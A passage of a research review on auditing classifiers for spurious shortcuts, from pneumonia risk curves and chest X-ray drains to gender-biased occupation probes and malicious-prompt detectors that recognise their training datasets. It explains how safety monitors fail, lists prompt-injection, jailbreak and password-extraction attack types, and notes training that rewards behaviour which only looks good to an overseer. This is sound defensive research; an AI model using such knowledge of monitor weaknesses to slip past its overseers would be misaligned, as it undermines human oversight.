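*Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* (Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues, 2024) measured these abilities. GPT-4 read 64 of 75 values correctly and found the largest jump in 27 of 31 curves. It recognised 11 of the 12 curves that only rose or only fell, but wrongly put 9 of 50 others in that group, most of which nearly qualified. To check that GPT-4 was reading the curves rather than relying on the history it knew, the researchers swapped the values for men and women in a model of survival on the Titanic. GPT-4 followed the altered curve, reporting that men were more likely to survive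 and calling this counterintuitive. The researchers did not test whether the surprises it reported were real.

The newest work does cover that, though its language model queried the models instead of reading their curves. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, trained eight models on records of stroke patients, including two additive ones, and made 24 copies with one planted flaw each. Some copies underestimated the risk for a subgroup of patients, some reversed a known risk factor, and some had an implausible step in a curve. The reversed risk factors closely resemble the asthma effect. GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times without knowing which ones were flawed. It could only submit patient data and see the predictions.

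GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits and put it first on its list of problems in 68 of those 69. The three failures were all on one model, which had the smallest of the reversed effects. A conventional program that Liu and Yang wrote to look for these three kinds of flaw found all 24. The instructions to GPT-6 Astra also named the three kinds, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would find a flaw of an unexpected kind.

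False alarms were a bigger problem. Of 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60 per cent failed the check. Most of these failures described something that was in the model but too small to pass, typically a step of about 0.15 in log-odds. Audits of the additive models, whose curves are made of steps, produced an average of 22.5 reports each, the most of any model type. GPT-6 Astra also listed 601 unexpected relationships in the unflawed models, and 11 per cent of them held up in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6 per cent for random pairs of features. An additive monitor would pose the same difficulty, because a language model could point out every odd step in its curves but someone would still have to test which ones matter.

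### Conditions that made the audit work

The pneumonia model had 56 terms, few enough to read in full. Caruana and colleagues would show experts every term of a model with fewer than 100. In the same paper, they fitted an additive model to the records of 195,901 patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. It had 3,956 features and was as accurate as boosted trees, with an AUC of 0.78 for both. They examined only its predictions for three patients and the six terms that added most to each one's risk. This explains those predictions well, but it would have missed a harmful curve that did not affect the three patients.

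Making a model smaller can worsen its predictions. Hegselmann and colleagues cut their mortality model from 714 features to 34 so that doctors could review it, and the AUC dropped from 0.87 to 0.85, about the same as logistic regression with all 714. Some terms were still hard to judge separately. The features included both the total score on a coma scale and its component scores, each with its own curve, so a reader had to consider those curves together.

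Every pneumonia feature also had a fixed meaning before anyone trained the model. Heart rate is measured in beats per minute and is usually between 60 and 100 in a healthy adult, so the researchers could tell that something was wrong when a dataset had no values in that range. For most features, doctors also had an expectation about the curve. They know that asthma, failing kidneys and old age make pneumonia more dangerous, so a curve that shows the opposite stands out, and they knew enough about hospital routine to suggest an explanation.

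People who read the curves of a monitor built on sparse autoencoder features have much less knowledge to check them against than the clinicians had. The hallucination detector RAGLens uses 1,000 such features. Their names are a language model's guesses, and nobody has an established view of how steeply the risk of an invented fact should rise with any of them.

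## Chest X-ray classifiers that rely on drains and scanner marks

The pneumonia audit used variables that hospitals had recorded, such as age and asthma. A neural network that classifies X-rays starts from pixels and forms its own features during training, so there is no ready list of variables to check. Researchers first found shortcuts in these networks without reading any features, by testing the networks at new hospitals, examining the networks' mistakes and altering images. Later work on reading features could build on these cases. The evidence applies to AI monitors mostly by analogy, because these networks diagnose patients, but a monitor built on activations also uses features that nobody chose.

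### Recognising the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Pneumonia was present in 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2 per cent of the NIH images. A network trained on both sets had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

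Much of the 0.931 came from telling the two hospitals apart. Ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate gives an AUC of 0.861, because in nearly three-quarters of all pairs of a sick and a healthy patient, the sick one came from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from the NIH. Within a single hospital, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, the network scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

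A separate network, trained to identify which hospital an image came from, was right for more than 99.9 per cent of images from both hospitals. One strong clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right. Cropping out the token would not have hidden the hospital, because in a sample of NIH images divided into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the source with at least 95 per cent certainty.

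This result shows that the images contain information about the hospital, but not that the pneumonia network relies on it. A feature is present if some classifier could read it from the input or the activations, and a model relies on it if changing the feature would change the model's output. To test reliance, Zech and colleagues built five datasets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5 per cent. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals. When both hospitals had the same rate, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9 per cent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 per cent at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 at the two hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because that dataset had only 39 pneumonia cases, but the rise at the two training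 hospitals is hard to explain unless the network was using the hospital as a cue.

### Chest drains

A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network trained on the NIH images. A radiologist reviewed its errors and noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. The radiologist then labelled the pneumothorax cases in the test set and found a drain in 80 per cent of them. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, but it was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one.

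The network therefore did worst on patients with an untreated pneumothorax, who needed it most because the condition can be fatal but is usually harmless once treated. As with asthma in the pneumonia model, the data reflected the effects of treatment. Testing at another hospital might not expose the problem, because doctors elsewhere use drains too. Zech and colleagues had already warned that a model with this kind of shortcut could perform well at other hospitals and still be of little clinical use.

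Finding the drains this way depended on an expert noticing a pattern. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried a less laborious method, which grouped the pneumothorax images by the network's internal activations and compared error rates between groups. Drains appeared in 84 per cent of the low-error group and 17 per cent of the high-error group, so the activations separated the two kinds of case fairly well without any drain labels. But the method did not usefully separate a set of bone X-rays. The more usual audit compares accuracy across categories in patient records, and *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that this audit cannot detect failures tied to image characteristics that nobody recorded.

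### COVID-19 and perfect confounding

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many took their positive images from one source and their negative images from another. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a dataset from 408 positive images, collected from scientific publications and websites, and more than 112,000 negative images from the NIH. Their network did well on new images from the same sources but lost half its predictive performance on images from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain.

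They looked for the cause with saliency maps, which colour each pixel by its influence on the prediction. The maps highlighted the lungs in some images, but also the left-right markers, the image edges and the position of the shoulders. To test the effect of the markers, they swapped those of a positive and a negative image. The log-odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive image and rose by 13.85 for the negative one, and that rise multiplies the odds by about a million. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had as large an effect.

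Testing at a new hospital can also miss shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets, and that the same difference in positioning between positive and negative images appeared in both. Part of the performance that remained in Spain could therefore also have come from shortcuts. Better data collection may help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports telltale differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a widely available COVID-19 dataset, and none in three datasets curated by medical professionals, though this rules out only those two cues.

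When every positive image comes from one source and every negative image from another, the source and the disease are perfectly confounded: they always coincide, so the training data can't show which of them matters. A small example makes this clear. Suppose a network computes the score

s = −3 + w₁p + w₂d

where p is 1 if the lung has collapsed and 0 otherwise, and d is 1 if there is a drain and 0 otherwise. If p and d are equal in every training image, only the sum w₁ + w₂ affects the training scores. The weights (6, 0), (3, 3) and (0, 6) all give a probability of 95 per cent to every sick patient and 5 per cent to every healthy one. For a patient with a collapsed lung and no drain, they give 95, 50 and 5 per cent.

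Settling the choice requires either someone who knows that a drain is a treatment or new images in which either the drain or the disease appears without the other. More data of the same kind would not help, nor would a test set drawn from the same source. Methods that give extra weight to rare counterexamples also fail, because the data contains none. An additive model would show which weights the fitting procedure had produced, but an auditor would still need outside knowledge to tell whether they were the right ones. A misuse monitor faces the same problem if all the attacks in its training data come from one collection and all the harmless prompts from another.

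### Explanations that need a suspect

Earlier work had already implicated the markers, so DeGrave and colleagues had reason to examine them. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations produced after training also help people who don't already suspect a particular cue. They used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and planted a cue (a hospital tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background) in one class of the training images. They called a model spurious if adding the cue to images it had assigned to other classes moved more than 85 per cent of them into the cue's class. In a normal model, the figure was below 10 per cent for every cue.

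When an image contained the tag, the saliency maps of spurious models highlighted it, but the maps of normal models often did too. Adebayo and colleagues compared the normal models' maps with an ideal map that marked only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical and unrelated images score close to 0. The similarity was 0.46 to 0.61 for hand X-rays and 0.73 to 0.81 for dogs. An auditor could easily conclude from such a map that a model relied on the tag when the tag did not affect its output. The auditor also has to pick images that contain the tag, since a map can't highlight it otherwise. None of the mapping methods reliably revealed the blur.

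Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user defines with examples. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but missed the blur even when they tested for it. When they tested only for ordinary medical concepts, models that relied on spurious cues looked like normal ones.

Two hundred people then rated dog-breed classifiers from 1 (definitely don't deploy) to 5 (definitely deploy). Those who weren't warned about possible cues gave the spurious model a median rating of 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation and 4 with no explanation, so the explanations made them a little more doubtful but did not lead them to reject the model. Among those who were warned, only TCAV users rejected it, with a median of 2. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) uses a different evaluation and argues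 that some explanations may detect unknown cues, so the result doesn't rule out every method. It does suggest that an auditor should start from a list of what the model uses instead of guessing what to ask about.

### A shorter list of learned features

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, produced such a list by refitting the last layer of a trained network. This layer is linear in the learned features, so it is already an additive model, like a linear probe, but its size is a problem. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, has 2,048 features for each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs.

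The researchers kept the features fixed and fitted new weights with the elastic net, a regression method that minimises

error + λ [ α Σ|wᵢ| + ½(1 − α) Σwᵢ² ]

The first term in the brackets is the LASSO's penalty, which removes weak features, and the second shrinks large weights. A larger λ leaves fewer features. With about 20 to 30 features per class, accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 74.0 to 72.2 per cent. With fewer than ten features, the accuracy of a toxic comment detector fell from 83.3 to 82.5 per cent.

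Reading only the largest weights of the original layer would have been a poor substitute for reading the sparse one. When Wong and colleagues restricted a sentiment classifier's original layer to its five highest-weighted features, accuracy fell from 91.5 to 53.1 per cent, close to guessing. The sparse version kept its full accuracy of 90.4 per cent with five features. An auditor who read only the top five features would therefore have missed most of what mattered in the original model but very little in the sparse one.

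In a test of whether people could understand the sparse layer, online workers saw pictures of five features for an unnamed class, with their weights, and chose which of three images the model would rate highest for that class. They were right 63 per cent of the time for the sparse layer and 36 per cent for the original one, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. They did not have to decide whether the features were legitimate, which was the question the doctors who read risk curves had disagreed on.

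In another study, workers looked at images that strongly activated a feature, described what the images had in common, and said whether it belonged to the object or its surroundings. They linked a chain-link fence to the class "ballplayer" and water to "snorkel". When the researchers added these patterns to other photographs, the sparse model changed its prediction accordingly. These spurious cues were unusually easy to judge because most people can tell which part of a photograph is the ballplayer and which is the fence.

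The toxic-comment detectors are the closest to a safety monitor, although they check what people write rather than what an AI does. One detector was known to treat mentions of identity groups as signs of toxicity, and developers had trained a second to avoid this. Wong and colleagues fitted sparse layers to both and made word clouds for the features. Words for nationalities, religions and sexual identities made up 27 per cent of the first detector's clouds for toxic features. The attempt to remove the bias seemed to have reversed it, because such words made up 43 per cent of the second detector's clouds for non-toxic features.

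The researchers tested a prediction from that reading by adding the word "christianity" to the end of toxic comments that the second detector had caught. The sparse version then passed 74.4 per cent of them as harmless, and the detector with its original layer passed 62.2 per cent. This is good evidence for auditing by reading features, because the sparse version revealed a serious failure in the detector it was built from, and a direct test confirmed it.

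### Language models as judges of spurious features

Someone still has to judge the features on a list. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used a language model to do this. Most of them work at Goodfire, which sells interpretability work and so has a commercial interest in the outcome. In one experiment, they returned to chest drains, using CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 chest X-rays.

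They made the confounding perfect. Of 1,152 training images, half showed both a pneumothorax and a drain, and half showed neither. An existing network, RAD-DINO, turned each image into activations for small patches, and a linear classifier made the diagnosis from their average. RAD-DINO itself stayed fixed. The search for shortcuts then went as follows:

1. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 features on the patch activations, allowing 64 to be active at a time.
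2. They kept the 120 features whose peak activation best separated training images with and without a pneumothorax.
3. For each feature, they showed the language model Claude Opus 5.5 the five training images that activated it most, with the active patches highlighted.
4. Claude described the highlighted structure and scored it from 0 (clear evidence of pneumothorax) through 5 (ordinary anatomy or unclear) to 10 (clearly a spurious cue).
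5. The researchers kept the features that scored at least 8.

Claude did this under two sets of instructions. In the first, Claude was told that every pneumothorax case in the training data had a drain, and was asked to give a score for tubes and similar devices. This yielded 24 features. In the second, Claude was asked about spurious cues in general, with no mention of drains. This yielded 38 features, 18 of which were also on the first list. Besides drains, these 38 covered heart-monitor leads, text printed on the image and black borders.

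Claude did not see how each feature related to the diagnosis, or any drain labels. The labels could not have separated drains from disease anyway, because the two were perfectly confounded, so Claude had to rely on its knowledge of X-rays. But drains are a well-known shortcut that may have appeared in Claude's training data, and the general instructions included medical devices as an example of spurious cues. The experiment therefore only partly answers Adebayo and colleagues, whose users had no hint of what to look for.

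The next step was to stop the classifier from relying on the cue. The selected features served to sort another 600 images by how strongly they seemed to show it, separately for patients with and without a pneumothorax. The average difference in activations between high-scoring and low-scoring images gave a direction v. The researchers then trained the classifier to minimise

task error + λ × average of (∇s · v)²

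where s is the classifier's score and ∇s · v, called an attribution, measures how fast the score changes as the activations move along v. For a linear classifier s = w·z + b, where z is the list of activations, the attribution is simply w·v. The penalty pushes it towards zero. In the small example above, this amounts to choosing the weights (6, 0) from among the pairs that fit the training data equally well. The drain is still present in the activations, but the classifier no longer relies on it. Fel and colleagues also tried other attribution measures, and got better results by penalising eight directions than one, perhaps because drains vary in position and angle.

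They measured success by worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of pneumothorax and drain. The classifier scored 33.3 per cent without the penalty, and 56.0 per cent when trained on balanced data, in which drains were equally common with and without the disease. Several versions of the penalty that used the directions from Claude's features matched or exceeded 56.0 per cent, and the general instructions worked about as well as those that named the drain.

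That is a large improvement, but 56 per cent is still a poor result for a yes-or-no diagnosis. Each group also had only 25 test patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four points, and a narrow lead over balanced training is weak evidence of a real difference. The process also used some drain labels. The 600 images were balanced for both drains and disease, and the researchers chose the penalty's settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which requires knowing who has a drain. A team with only perfectly confounded images could not have done either.

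In other experiments, Fel and colleagues found that training a network against a concept detector can change how the network encodes the concept, so the detector may no longer work.

The method uses attributions rather than fitted curves. The autoencoder helped to find the directions, but the classifier was not an additive model on the autoencoder's features. Claude saw only what activated each feature, not how the feature affected the diagnosis. It could therefore recognise a drain as the wrong kind of evidence, but it could not notice when a legitimate feature affected the score in a strange way.

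## An occupation classifier that relied on gender

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment on text that came closer to auditing a monitor than the work on chest drains did, because the classifier was a linear probe on a language model's activations and people judged the features that most affected its output. They trained the probe to tell professors from nurses, using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. They then tried to remove its reliance on gender without using any biographies of male nurses or female professors. Sorting occupations is not a safety task, so the evidence is only by analogy, but a monitor built on activations could have the same parts.

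### The biographies

The biographies came from Bias in Bios, a public collection with labels for occupation and gender. In the training set, occupation and gender were perfectly confounded, as drains and disease were in the X-ray experiment. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses.

Marks and colleagues chose this extreme case because some tasks offer no counterexamples. They give the examples of data in which each class comes from a different source, as in the pneumonia X-rays, and of a language model trained on human approval. If good behaviour earns the same reward as behaviour that only looks good to the overseer, the training data can't distinguish the two.

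They built probes on Pythia-70M, a very small research model, and Gemma-2-2B, a larger one from Google. Each probe averaged the activations over all tokens, like the simplest probe in the Gemini study. Many Gemma layers worked equally well on the biased data, so they picked the one whose probe did worst on the balanced set, to leave the most room for improvement.

On the balanced set, the Pythia probe's answers matched the person's occupation 61.9 per cent of the time. They matched the person's gender, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female, 87.4 per cent of the time. A probe that ignored gender would score about 50 per cent on the second measure. Let a be the accuracy on male professors and female nurses, and b the accuracy on the other two groups. Since all four groups are the same size,

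occupation accuracy = (a + b) / 2

gender accuracy = (a + 1 − b) / 2

This gives a = 99.3 per cent and b = 24.5 per cent. The probe was almost perfect on the kinds of people it had seen in training but misclassified about three-quarters of the others.

### How SHIFT works

The repair method is called SHIFT, for Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming. It has four steps:

1. **Find the features that matter.** For each SAE feature, the program estimates how much the classifier's error would change if the feature were zero. The error is −log p, where p is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. Pythia had 16 autoencoders at different points in the model, with about half a million features in all, so testing each one directly would take too long. The program instead multiplies the feature's change (from its current value to zero) by the slope of the error, averaged over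 ten points along the way. It sums these estimates over the tokens of a biography, averages them over biographies and keeps the features with the largest effects.
2. **Judge each feature.** A person looks at the texts that activate the feature most, taken from a general collection, and at the words it makes the language model more likely to produce. The person then decides whether the feature is relevant to occupation.
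3. **Switch off the irrelevant features.** The program sets them to zero whenever the model reads a biography and lets the rest of the computation run as usual.
4. **Retrain, if needed.** The program fits the probe again on the same biased biographies, using activations from the trimmed model.

The first step left 67 features for Pythia and 46 for Gemma. Marks and colleagues judged 55 of the Pythia features and 43 of the Gemma features irrelevant. For example, they removed a feature that responded to female-related words in biographies of women and made words such as "husband" and "née" more likely, but kept one that responded to "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse).

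Ranking features by their effect on the score tests whether the classifier relies on gender, whereas searching for features that correlate with gender would only test whether information about gender is present. But like Claude in the search for drains, the judges saw no curves, so they could not spot a relevant feature with an odd effect on the score.

### What trimming achieved

The table gives accuracy on the balanced set, in per cent. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest occupation accuracy among the four groups. The ideal classifier is a probe trained on balanced data with the correct occupation labels.

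| Model and classifier | Occupation | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Pythia, trimmed | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| Pythia, trimmed and retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Pythia, ideal | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |
| Gemma, original | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Gemma, trimmed | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| Gemma, trimmed and retrained | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Gemma, ideal | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

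Trimming alone removed nearly all the reliance on gender in both models. In Gemma it also damaged the probe's ability to recognise occupations, but retraining restored that ability. The bias did not return, even though retraining on biased data could have brought it back through a feature that the judges had missed, as could happen with asthma in the pneumonia model. The trimmed features must therefore have carried most of the gender signal that the probe could use.

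Switching off the same number of random features changed almost nothing. Marks and colleagues also let a program choose which features to remove, using the gender labels in the balanced set. It reached 88.5 per cent occupation accuracy on Pythia, the same as the human judges, who worked without those labels, and 80.8 per cent on Gemma, somewhat better than the judges. The judges' method failed on the network's original neurons, because the researchers couldn't tell what most of them responded to.

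As with the asthma term, the repair lowered accuracy on the kinds of cases seen in training. By the formulas above, the retrained Pythia probe correctly classified 95.1 per cent of male professors and female nurses, down from 99.3 per cent.

A simpler method also did fairly well. Marks and colleagues listed 20 words related to the two occupations, such as "hospital" and "tenure", and trained a probe whose only inputs were the similarities between each biography's activations and those for each word. Its worst-group accuracy was 67.7 per cent on Pythia and 86.7 per cent on Gemma. This method works without finding the spurious cue, but it requires knowing in advance which concepts the classifier should use. Those concepts are easy to list for nurses and professors, and harder to list for an open-ended category such as misuse.

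The human judgments deserve some caution because the researchers did the judging themselves, after choosing gender as the cue, although they present SHIFT as a way to find cues that nobody anticipated. The features were also unusually easy to understand. Raters with a background in machine learning gave the SAE features that mattered most for this task an average interpretability score of 81.5 out of 100, compared with 52.8 for random SAE features.

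### The objection that single words give gender away

Critics argue that the task is too easy to show that SHIFT is useful. English biographies are full of words such as "she", "his" and "Mrs", and many of the features that affected the Pythia probe simply detected gendered pronouns or names. A word list could have found these words without an autoencoder.

The best evidence comes from *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024), which compared the effect of removing gender features at different points in Pythia, including the embedding, the list of numbers the model assigns to each token before the first layer. At the embedding, the model has not yet combined the token with its neighbours, so a feature can depend only on which token it is.

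| Where gender features were removed | Occupation accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 59% |
| Embedding and all five layers up to the probe | 88% |
| Embedding only | 86% |
| The five layers only | 84% |
| The probe's layer only, with a newer type of SAE | 90% |

Features of isolated tokens were enough to produce nearly all of the improvement. Critics also deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and trained an ordinary probe on the remaining text of the biased set. The probe did about as well as SHIFT with retraining, and it didn't require an autoencoder or anyone to judge features. This worked best when the probe used an early layer. At the layer used in the original experiment, the gain was smaller but still large.

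Removing features from the later layers worked too, and the single newer autoencoder gave the best result in the table, so these results don't show that SHIFT fails. But on this task SHIFT had no clear advantage over deleting words, and someone who compared word frequencies in the two classes would have noticed "he" and "she" at once.

A program can do that search. In *UNMASK* (2026), a language model proposes possible cues as yes-or-no rules that a computer can run on a text. The program then checks which rules correlate with the labels and which cues change the classifier's prediction when removed. The method needs no human labels for the cues and no autoencoder. It also worked on toxic comments and on data for comparing AI answers, which are closer to what a safety monitor handles. For cues that a short rule can describe, it is therefore an alternative to SHIFT that takes fewer resources.

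### How SAEBench turned the method into a test

SHIFT also became a way to evaluate autoencoders. If an autoencoder has separate features for gender and occupation, switching off the gender features should help a biased probe. In their 2024 paper, Karvonen and colleagues replaced the human judge with the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its agreement with human ratings was moderate, at 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for occupation on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model tended to miss features related to the concept. But scores with and without the judge were closely correlated, so the judge seemed unnecessary.

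The spurious correlation removal test in *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of eight tests for autoencoders, drops SHIFT's human reader. It trains a second probe to recognise the cue itself, such as gender, and switches off the features that contribute most to that probe. This requires labels for the cue, which SHIFT was designed not to need. The test measures how cleanly an autoencoder separates a known cue from the intended signal, but not whether a reader would have found the cue.

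The test does match the additive picture more closely than the original experiment. The autoencoder is at the same layer as the probe, so the probe's score can be written as

s = constant + (w·v₁)z₁ + (w·v₂)z₂ + … + w·e

where w is the probe's list of weights, zᵢ is the value of a feature, vᵢ is its direction in activation space and e is the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Each feature contributes a straight line, and switching one off deletes its term. The last term has no readable parts, so any gender information in it survives the trimming.

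The test's score is the share of the lost accuracy that trimming recovers:

(accuracy after trimming − original accuracy) / (ideal accuracy − original accuracy)

Using the figures Marks and colleagues report before retraining, this gives (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86 for Pythia but only 0.30 for Gemma. The test never retrains the probe, so it would miss most of the improvement in Gemma.

In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues used four pairs of occupations and four pairs of Amazon product categories, with the reviewer's sentiment as the cue for the product categories. They evaluated more than 200 autoencoders and focused on removing 20 features, few enough for a person to inspect. For most types of autoencoder, scores fell as the number of features grew from about 4,000 to 65,000. The researchers suspect that larger autoencoders split a general concept into many narrow ones. Matryoshka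 autoencoders, which learn general and specific features in nested groups, were an exception. If this explanation is right, an auditor using a larger autoencoder may get more precise features but have to find more of them to remove one cue.

Probes also differed in which signal they relied on. In the 2024 work, Karvonen and colleagues found that their Gemma probes relied mainly on occupation, even though Marks and colleagues had built one that relied mainly on gender. The size of the training batches could change the balance. The benchmark therefore sometimes removes occupation features instead of gender features. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explains that it removes features for whichever attribute the probe starts out better at predicting. For monitors, this means that auditing one probe can't show that another is free of spurious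 cues, even if both use the same model and training data.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) later found the benchmark unreliable. Chanin, who had also worked on SAEBench, tested it on artificial activations with known true features and used those features to build a perfect autoencoder. With 10 features removed, this autoencoder scored below 11 of 35 trained autoencoders. With 50 or more removed, better autoencoders tended to get lower scores. On real activations from Gemma, some scores fell as training went on. Chanin recommends avoiding the test, but researchers still use it, for example in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026).

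One standard Gemma autoencoder in the audit scored 0.17 with 10 features removed and 0.35 with 500. These low scores could mean that cues are usually harder to remove than gender was from Pythia, but they could also reflect the test's flaws. The finding about larger autoencoders is uncertain for the same reason.

### Cues that no single word carries

The occupation probe shows that a reader can find and remove a spurious cue even when the data contains no counterexamples. The reader knew that being a woman is not part of being a nurse, which the data could not show. A team that has only one collection of attacks could use the same kind of knowledge to check its monitor for spurious cues.

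But gender had a familiar name, appeared in single tokens such as "she" and was easy to tell apart from occupation. Suppose contractors wrote all the attacks in a monitor's training set and ordinary users wrote the harmless prompts. The contractors write complete sentences and explain the background before they ask for anything, while the users write briefly and make typing errors. The monitor could learn this difference in style, which couldn't be removed by deleting individual words.

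The signal might be spread over 30 features for punctuation, politeness, sentence length and so on, each adding 0.1 to the log-odds. Together they would multiply the odds of an alarm by about 20, but each alone would multiply them by only about 1.1. All of them could fall below the threshold in SHIFT's first step, and nobody would look at them. Even if a person saw a feature for "explains the background before making a request", its relevance would be hard to judge, because real attackers often invent a harmless purpose.

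A similar problem arises when a word's significance depends on context. An attacker might use the word "patient" in a cover story, but a nurse might also use it in an innocent question. A feature that separates the two uses has to draw on the surrounding text, so its description will be longer and less certain than "female pronouns". Researchers have also tried trimming shortcut features from detectors of malicious prompts, where the cue can be the style of a whole dataset. A convincing test of SHIFT on a monitor would use a cue that deleting every telltale word does not remove, and would compare the trimmed monitor with one trained on the edited text.

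## Malicious-prompt detectors that recognise their training datasets

Developers usually train malicious-prompt detectors on several public datasets, each with its own topics, layout and style. A detector can therefore score well by recognising which dataset a prompt comes from. *When Benchmarks Lie*, by Max Fomin of the security company Zenity, is the most direct study of this problem. Fomin trained detectors on 18 datasets, tested them on datasets they had not seen, and examined the SAE features with the largest weights. The detectors are real safety monitors, so the results are direct evidence about such monitors, although each feature has a linear weight instead of a curve.

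### What the datasets contain

The 18 datasets hold about 105,000 prompts, 47 per cent of them malicious. Some attacks ask outright for harmful content, some are jailbreaks, and some try to extract a secret password. Others are prompt injections, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email, a web page or other material an AI reads while working for someone else. The harmless prompts include general questions, writing tasks and emails from the energy company Enron. For most tests, Fomin merged the smallest dataset into a similar one, which left 17. Six of these contain only attacks, five only harmless prompts, and six both.

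A detector can learn shortcuts from a dataset with a single class because anything that identifies the dataset also predicts the label. All 10,114 prompts in Mosscap, the password dataset, are attacks, and all come with the same instructions to an assistant that must guard the password "LIGHTHOUSE". A detector could get every one right by flagging those instructions, whatever the user asks for.

The datasets are also easy to tell apart. A classifier trained on SAE features from Llama-3.1-8B identified the correct dataset for 96.6 per cent of prompts, compared with 5.6 per cent for random guessing among the 18 datasets. As with the networks that could identify a hospital from an X-ray, this doesn't show that an attack detector relies on this information.

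### Leaving one dataset out

An ordinary test holds back some prompts from each dataset, so the detector is trained and tested on prompts from the same datasets. In a leave-one-dataset-out test, the researcher trains on all the datasets but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for every dataset. Recognising the training datasets then doesn't help the detector. The table compares the results of the two tests for linear probes on four language models.

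| Model | Ordinary AUC | AUC on left-out datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin reports gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 points (a point is 0.01 of AUC), though the rounded figures for the smallest model imply a gap of nearly 17. On Llama, the chance that the probe ranks a random harmless prompt above a random attack rises from 0.4 to 8.8 per cent.

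Results for individual datasets differed widely from the average. When the probe had not trained on Mosscap, its accuracy there fell from 99.5 per cent to 79.4 per cent. The same test on Jayavibhav lowered accuracy from 94.5 per cent to 69.1 per cent. Half of Jayavibhav is attacks, so datasets with a single class are not the whole explanation. Accuracy on SafeGuard, another mixed dataset, barely changed. The results also depended on the model. On InjecAgent, which hides instructions in the output of software tools, the Llama probe caught 98.9 per cent of the attacks and the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none. No single alarm threshold would suit every dataset, because the best threshold for a left-out dataset ranged from a probability of 0.01 to 0.73.

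Reliance on dataset cues is only one possible reason for the gap. Leaving out Mosscap also removes nearly all the examples of password extraction, so the detector is tested on an unfamiliar attack as well as an unfamiliar style. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (Akhi, 2026) measures the effect of unfamiliar attacks with 5,441 artificial prompts, designed so that neither the position of an instruction nor words such as "ignore" would reveal the label. A detector scored 100 per cent on a random split, but 75.5 per cent when the training data left out three types of attack. Adding 24 examples of two of those types raised its score on part of the test from 66.7 to 96.5 per cent. A detector can evidently fail on new attacks even when its training data contains few of the usual shortcuts.

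Fomin ran a similar test that left out whole categories of attack. AUC fell by another 2.8 points, and accuracy on direct requests for harmful content fell from 71.1 to 44.6 per cent. Training on either of the two datasets in that category had apparently helped the detector on the other.

### The retention score

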